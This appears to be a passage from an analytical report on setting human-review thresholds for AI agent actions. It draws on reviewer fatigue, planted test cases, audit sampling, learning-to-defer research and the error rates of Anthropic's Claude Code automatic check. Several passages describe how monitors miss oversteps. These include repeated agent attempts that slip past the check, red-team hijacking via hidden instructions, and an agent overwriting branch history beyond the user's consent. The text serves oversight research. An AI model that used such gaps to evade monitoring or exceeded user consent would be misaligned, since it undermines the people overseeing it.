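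Grading requests by severity could direct reviewers' attention to the worst ones. If the system marked the riskiest 15 of its 77 daily requests as urgent, 26% of those would concern incidents, compared with 5% of the rest. Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug warnings where warnings were graded, and 34% where they were not. The comparison involved only two hospitals, and the 100% rate may mean that the software didn't let clinicians override those warnings.

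In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, clinicians at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most overrides were probably sensible and the label was too broad. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle "maybe" alert level, and in their first experiment it made performance on the joystick task worse. Even when grading succeeds, if reviewers stop reading the lower-grade alerts, the threshold has in effect risen, though the records still show that a person approved the actions those alerts flagged.

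Airports use a different remedy. Real bombs hardly ever appear in baggage, so software adds prerecorded images of weapons to some X-rays. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that regulators in many countries require this to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much.

Planted cases directly counter self-sustaining inattention. The skimming reviewer receives 39 requests a day at a threshold of 5%. If nobody tells the reviewer about missed planted cases, six a day would be enough to lift the share of incidents found above one in 20. If the reviewer hears about every planted case, including the missed ones, one a day is enough, so most of the benefit comes from the feedback. Under the straight-line curve, each planted case loses 3.8 units, 1 for the review and 2.8 for the fatigue it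 adds. At one case a day, that loss is small compared with the benefit of restoring a 90% catch rate, if reviewers respond as the model assumes.

The same test cases also measure the catch rate, since real incidents are too rare to measure it quickly. But even 100 test cases leave the estimate uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and running them at one per working day takes about five months. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough and using a large library of items that represent what screeners must find.

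However, the fact that regulators require planted images does not show that the images keep screeners alert, and the burst experiments that raised detection also raised false alarms. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some planted images look artificial or show unrealistic scenes, which could make them less effective. A reviewer of agents might similarly learn to spot test commands that do not fit the task. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting a false command is technically simple, but writing one that suits the session is harder.

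### Incidents that nobody sees

The main objection to a higher threshold is that more of the harm comes from actions no person reviewed. At 77 requests a day in the running example, 3.0 incidents never reach the reviewer, and the reviewer approves another 3.1 by mistake. At the higher threshold, with 39 requests a day, 4.3 never reach the reviewer, and the reviewer approves 1.4 by mistake. The total still falls slightly, from 6.1 to 5.7.

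A high threshold makes errors in the model harder to find. Suppose an operator overestimates fatigue and sets the threshold at 12%. Precision is high, and the reviewers are fresh and stop most of the escalated incidents. All the figures the operator routinely sees improve, but the system lets six of the ten daily incidents through without review. If the system also underrates one kind of incident, a high threshold keeps reviewers from seeing the borderline cases in which they might have noticed the pattern.

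This is a good reason to distrust a threshold that rests only on an assumed curve. It is a weaker reason to send more requests, because incidents also go unseen when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can be saturated long before a failure gets through and reveals it. Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts facing constant low-value alerts adopt blanket rules to suppress them and skim by severity, which leaves blind spots that attackers can exploit. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to let almost any command through. They had in effect raised the threshold themselves, without regard to the risk of each command.

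*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also argues against reviewing everything, but its author has not measured reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews or the defects that get through. The benefit of this design is therefore untested.

The value of what the operator learns from a review can be subtracted from c, the cost of the review. If each review near the threshold taught the operator something worth 1 unit, that would cancel the cost, and the best volume would rise from 39 requests a day to about 47, with a threshold of 4.2%. Beyond that point, an extra request would cause the reviewer to miss more than it reveals. The eight extra reviews would all cover actions just below the old threshold, whereas random audits also cover actions further down, which the system rates as safe.

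## How can the threshold be set and corrected in a running system?

An operator can set a first threshold from estimates of the loss, the review cost and the catch rate, then correct it as results come in. But review records cover only the actions that people reviewed. If the system rates a dangerous kind of action as safe, nobody reviews it, and the records never show the mistake. People discover some missed incidents later, for example when a website goes down, but a leaked password may go unnoticed.

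### Errors that persist

Suppose the threshold is 5%, and one kind of action is an incident 8% of the time. The system escalates these actions at first and estimates their risk from the results. There is a 19% chance that the first 20 reviews find no incident. If that happens, the estimated risk falls to zero, so the system stops asking for review and gets no new results to correct the estimate. But if a safe kind of action looks dangerous at first, the system keeps asking, and later reviews bring the estimate down.

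Reviews of actions just above the threshold provide the quickest check. With a threshold of 5%, the system in the running example sends 39 requests a day. About 21 have an estimated risk between 5% and 10%, and on average 6.9% of those should be incidents. After 20 working days the operator would have about 430 such reviews containing 30 incidents, which is enough to place the true rate between about 5% and 10%. If the rate came out at 20%, the system would be underestimating risks near the threshold and should probably escalate some actions that it now rates below 5%. The operator has to use the catch rate on planted cases to allow for incidents that the reviewer missed.

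This check doesn't cover actions that the system rates as very safe. For those, someone has to audit a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review.

### How many audits are enough?

At a threshold of 5%, the system misses 43% of incidents, or about 4.3 a day among 961 unreviewed actions. An auditor checking a random sample of those actions would find about one incident in every 220. The table shows how precisely an operator could estimate the miss rate if the auditor recognised every incident.

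| Audits | Incidents found, on average | 95% interval for the miss rate | Working days at 10 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 2 | 8% to 73% | 45 |
| 1,100 | 5 | 20% to 64% | 110 |
| 3,350 | 15 | 30% to 55% | 335 |
| 13,400 | 60 | 37% to 49% | 1,340 |

Ten audits a day take up about 10% of the reviewer's capacity, and at that rate even a rough estimate takes more than a year. Under the fatigue curve assumed earlier, the audits also add about 38 units to a daily loss of 610, because they make the reviewer less attentive to everything else.

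The operator could find incidents faster by auditing actions just below the threshold. The riskiest 126 of the unreviewed actions contain 2.7 of the 4.3 missed incidents, so audits there find incidents about five times as often as random audits. But the other 835 actions contain the rest, and they include the ones the system could be most wrong about. To estimate the total number of missed incidents, the best plan is to put about a third of the audits in the riskier group and the rest in the safer one. This needs only 27% fewer audits than a purely random sample.

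### Choosing which cases to learn from

A system can also send reviewers the cases whose labels it would learn the most from. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this for social networks, where people can review only a tiny share of posts. They report that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023.

In the model, the platform sees what type of post has arrived, such as a text or a video, but learns how harmful it is only if a person reviews it. The platform decides whether to keep or remove the post for now, whether to send it to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer should take next. A wrong decision to keep or remove a post does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or the post's lifetime ends.

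Let r be the average loss per period from an unreviewed post when the platform makes the better choice for that type of post. If half of all text posts do one unit of harm per period and the other half do one unit of good, r is 0.5 whether the platform keeps or removes them. If 95% of videos do one unit of harm per period and the other 5% do one unit of good, the platform should remove them all, and r is 0.05.

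When the platform already knows these averages, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Keep the post if its type does no harm on average, and otherwise remove it.
2. Send it to review if β × r × lifetime is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting.
3. Review the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, starting with its oldest post.

The longer the queue, the higher the threshold for sending another item to review, and β sets how long the queues may grow. β equals 1 divided by the square root of (number of types × longest lifetime). In one simulation, the two types are texts, which last 10,000 periods, and videos, which last 1,000, so β is about 0.007. A text then goes to review if no more than 35 others are waiting, but a video goes only if no other video is waiting.

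When the averages are unknown, a common method is to assume that r is as high as the evidence allows, so that unfamiliar types look worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. Before anyone has reviewed a video, the platform assumes that r is 1 for videos, and up to eight of them join the queue. But at least 35 texts are usually waiting, and both types take the same time to review, so the third step always picks a text. Because nobody ever reviews a video, the platform has no evidence against videos and keeps them all, although 95% are harmful.

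Their solution is a second queue with room for one post, which reviewers always take first. When this queue is empty, the next post goes there if the evidence does not yet show whether its type is harmful on average. A type no longer qualifies once the evidence is clear, which limits how much of the reviewers' time this learning takes.

The guarantee compares the algorithm with an ideal policy that is given every average and has the same number of reviewers but no waiting. Once the system has run long enough, the extra loss per period grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. If the longest lifetime were 100 times as long, the limit on the extra loss would be ten times as high. Simple policies can do much worse. When reviewers can handle only half the posts, the extra loss is proportional to the lifetime whether the system queues every post or none. The guarantee allows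 for changes in staffing and in the number of posts, but it describes a rate of growth, so an operator can't use it to predict an actual loss.

In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, the version with known averages had an extra loss close to zero, far below that of five rules that ignored the queue. In a second simulation, adding the second queue let the platform discover early that videos were mostly harmful, while the version without it reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods. Neither simulation used real posts. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right and that the average harm of each type never changes.

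An operator could use the same idea when an agent gets a new tool. Suppose the system rates the risk of every use at 1% because it lacks evidence about the tool, so none reaches the 5% threshold. A reserved place in the queue would send these actions to the reviewer one at a time. By the 3/n rule of thumb, 60 reviews without an incident show that the average risk is below 5%, and they take five hours. That is far less work than auditing everything, because it covers only one tool. Unlike a decision about a post, which reviewers can correct later, an irreversible action has to wait for its review. Some audits also have to continue indefinitely, since a tool that was safe in its first 60 uses may become dangerous after an update.

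### From a fixed price to a limited queue

Lykouris and Weng extended an approach called *learning to defer*, in which a system learns from data when to leave a decision to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lists 2018 work by Madras and colleagues among the approach's foundations. In the classic form of learning to defer, each deferral carries a fixed penalty however busy the experts are, as in the break-even rule for a single review. The early methods also learned from a fixed collection of cases with known answers, so they did not have to handle labels that arrive only after a review.

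Later papers limit different things. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to train a deferral rule, but does not limit how often the trained system asks. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during operation who should take each task, while keeping each worker's long-run load within a limit. A long-run limit still permits long waits, because an average of 77 requests a day could mean none on Monday and 154 on Tuesday.

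Saketos and colleagues account for both the queue and the missing labels. In their system, a language model answers questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer, such as how many of several attempts agreed. The accuracy of answers at each level is unknown. The system uses Wang and Rachev's rule to decide when to ask the experts, which adds the future cost of a longer queue to the cost of a review.

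To avoid being misled by a lucky start, the system uses the lowest accuracy that the evidence allows. If n reviews at some level found a share ĥ of the answers to be right, that is the smallest q for which

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

T is the number of rounds in the whole run, and kl(ĥ, q) measures how far the observed accuracy ĥ is from q, based on how surprising the results would be if q were the true accuracy. When all n answers were right, the smallest q is e^(−(log T + log log T)/n). An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day for 250 days has a T of 250,000. After 20 reviews without an incident, the upper limit on the risk is still 53%, and it takes about 290 such reviews to lower it to 5%. This is far more than 60 reviews because the system repeats the test all year, and each repetition adds another chance of a misleading result.

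Saketos and colleagues prove that the total loss added by learning grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the run's length, so a run four times as long about doubles it. In their test with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when they were slower. Caution alone is enough here because the language model's answer is fixed and the system only has to learn when to ask. Lykouris and Weng's platform also has to learn what to remove, and it chooses the order of reviews. Saketos and colleagues also assume perfect experts and accuracies that never change.

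### Steering by the number of alerts

Some operators choose how many alerts they want instead of estimating risks. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) gives a method for doing this with software that detects unusual events on a computer network. The software learns a probability distribution of normal events. An event's *p-value* is the probability, under that distribution, of an event at least as unlikely. If the system raises an alert whenever the p-value is β or less, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of events. An operator who wants no more than 39 alerts per 1,000 events sets β to 3.9%.

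The result holds for any distribution, so one setting can serve many different detectors. Bridges and colleagues used it to control the alerts from about 2,500 constantly changing detectors, which scored more than 1.5 million events in five hours. Control is less precise when many events are equally unlikely. In one of their examples, the operator can get either no alerts or alerts for a sixth of all events. The p-value measures only how unusual an event is, so a harmful action that looks ordinary may not trigger an alert.

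The limit on alerts holds only while events follow the learned distribution, so the number of alerts rises during a surge of unusual events. Bridges and colleagues treat this as useful, because too many alerts show that the model no longer fits and should relearn what is normal. But an attack can also cause too many alerts, and a detector that relearns during an attack may learn to treat it as normal.

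Adjusting the cut-off to keep the number of requests constant removes even this warning. Suppose incidents in the running example rise from 10 to 100 per 1,000 actions.

| | Normal day | Surge, same cut-off | Surge, held to 39 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 39 | 87 | 39 |
| Incidents escalated | 5.7 of 10 | 57 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Precision | 15% | 65% | 84% |
| Incidents nobody reviews | 4.3 | 43 | 67 |
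| True risk at the cut-off | 5% | 37% | 67% |

If the system sends a fixed number of requests, the workload looks normal and the precision looks excellent, but 67 incidents a day go unreviewed, and the system lets through actions that are more likely than not to be incidents. If it keeps the same cut-off instead, requests suddenly double, and the operator can tell that something has changed. No threshold can solve the problem by itself, because about 40 incidents would get past the system even if the reviewer used all 96 reviews. The operator should pause the agents or find more reviewers.

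### Pooling weak signals

An attack often consists of several steps, none of which looks serious enough to review. *Risk-based alerting*, which became popular with users of the security software Splunk, adds up the evidence about one computer or user. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each event is unremarkable alone, but all three on one machine within a day could mean that malicious software is stealing data.

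They tested five assumptions about which alerts are more likely to be true:

- the rule that raised the alert has a high severity level
- many alerts occur close together on the same machine
- several different rules raise alerts close together
- the type of alert is rare
- the alert does not recur at regular intervals.

A weighted combination of all five assumptions produced the 92% ranking accuracy given earlier, compared with 87% for the best single assumption. The data came from one company network and four test environments, so its accuracy on other networks is less certain. The ranking needs no training data, so it can work without labels, but an operator needs labels to check whether the weights suit their network.

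The same approach could help with agents. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords, compresses a folder and connects to an unfamiliar server, and each action triples the odds that the session has gone wrong. Any one of these actions would raise a starting risk of 1% to 2.9%, which is below the 5% threshold. If the three signals are independent, together they would raise it to 21%, so the system should ask one question about the whole session.

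### Limits on averages and extremes

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error, and constrained versions also limit quantities such as the use of reviewers. Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints* that such limits usually apply to averages. A queue that always has ten alerts has the same average as one with five alerts on nine days out of ten and 55 on the tenth. The second is far more dangerous, especially because the busiest periods often coincide with real attacks.

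Their system chooses between a quick look, a deep analysis and waiting for more information. It tries to minimise a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which has the general form

(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θ × loss)).

If the loss is the queue length and θ is 0.1, the steady queue scores 10 and the uneven one about 33. In simulations on two public network datasets, the queue was close to its capacity limit 12% to 14% of the time. Kovtun and colleagues report that their method controlled long backlogs without exceeding the budget for deep analysis.

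They also limit the share of attacks that the system may miss, which is possible with public data because every record has a label. In a running system, the operator would have to estimate the miss rate from audits, and the limit could be no more precise than that estimate.

### A threshold in daily use

In Claude Code's automatic check, fixed rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control. A model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

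| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real oversteps missed (of 52) | Simulated data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With these rates, the first stage would flag about 93 actions a day in the running example, nearly a full day's work for the reviewer. The second stage would leave about 12, eight of them incidents. A person reviewing everything the second stage cleared would read 81 actions to find one incident. With a catch rate of 76%, those reviews would use 81 units and prevent a loss of 79, so they would not be worthwhile even without a queue.

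The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. These can't include oversteps that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may be higher.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Isolated false alarms will rarely trigger this rule, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% it takes about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty. An agent that keeps attempting something dangerous is more likely to trigger it, but one of its attempts may succeed first. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions, and each miss is independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. The chance is lower if the agent repeats nearly the same command, and higher if each new attempt looks more innocent.

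Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. This result is weak evidence about the check itself, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

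### What the production data can show

Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and at least some of them save manual approval for riskier work. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the automatic check for most work but approves each step himself when a session touches live systems.

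The comparison also covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 20 with serious harm, and all 20 were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones in total, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and a model graded the harm. If that model and the automatic check miss the same dangers, automatic sessions will look safer than they are.

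A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Users willing to work in either mode would get one at random for each session, and people would grade a random sample of sessions, flagged or not. If serious harm occurred in 0.2% of sessions in one mode and 0.1% in the other, the trial would need about 23,500 graded sessions per mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

False alarms alone could explain why about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, a figure Vorwerck reports as evidence that the check is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

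### Replace the prompts or redesign them?

Anthropic argues that the check should replace most prompts because people barely read them and because the check stopped far more of the planted dangers than the paid testers did. Work also goes faster, since Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Vorwerck. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

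The same facts can support redesigning the prompts. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because they pay more attention to requests they can judge. Mitchell and colleagues also think that people currently oversee agents badly, and they want to change the conditions under which people do so.

The best argument for redesigning the prompt comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own errors, where most of the misses examined came from misreading the user's consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the check took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The user can clarify in seconds what a model would have to guess. But the prompt would have to ask whether the user wants to overwrite the history, instead of showing a raw command.

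A system can combine the two approaches. Before Anthropic released its check, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Engineers at Nuro and at the healthcare company Garner Health now use Anthropic's check but still want a person to approve messages sent to other people.

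Nobody appears to have tested whether redesigned prompts help people catch more dangerous commands. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, using the same planted commands and a randomly chosen prompt format, could test this. For now, the evidence for removing routine prompts is much better than for removing people from high-stakes decisions.

Removing prompts also removes a source of labels, since some of the 52 known oversteps were discovered because an employee refused them. Audits would have to supply labels instead, but the fewer incidents a check misses, the more audits it takes to find one. With the published error rates, the check in the running example would miss 1.7 incidents among 988 allowed actions a day, and an auditor would need about 8,700 audits to find 15 of them. A reviewer with only 12 blocked actions a day to look at could do 80 audits a day and finish in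 about 110 working days. Because only one audited action in 580 would be an incident, the operator would need to plant test cases among the audits to test whether the auditor was still paying attention.
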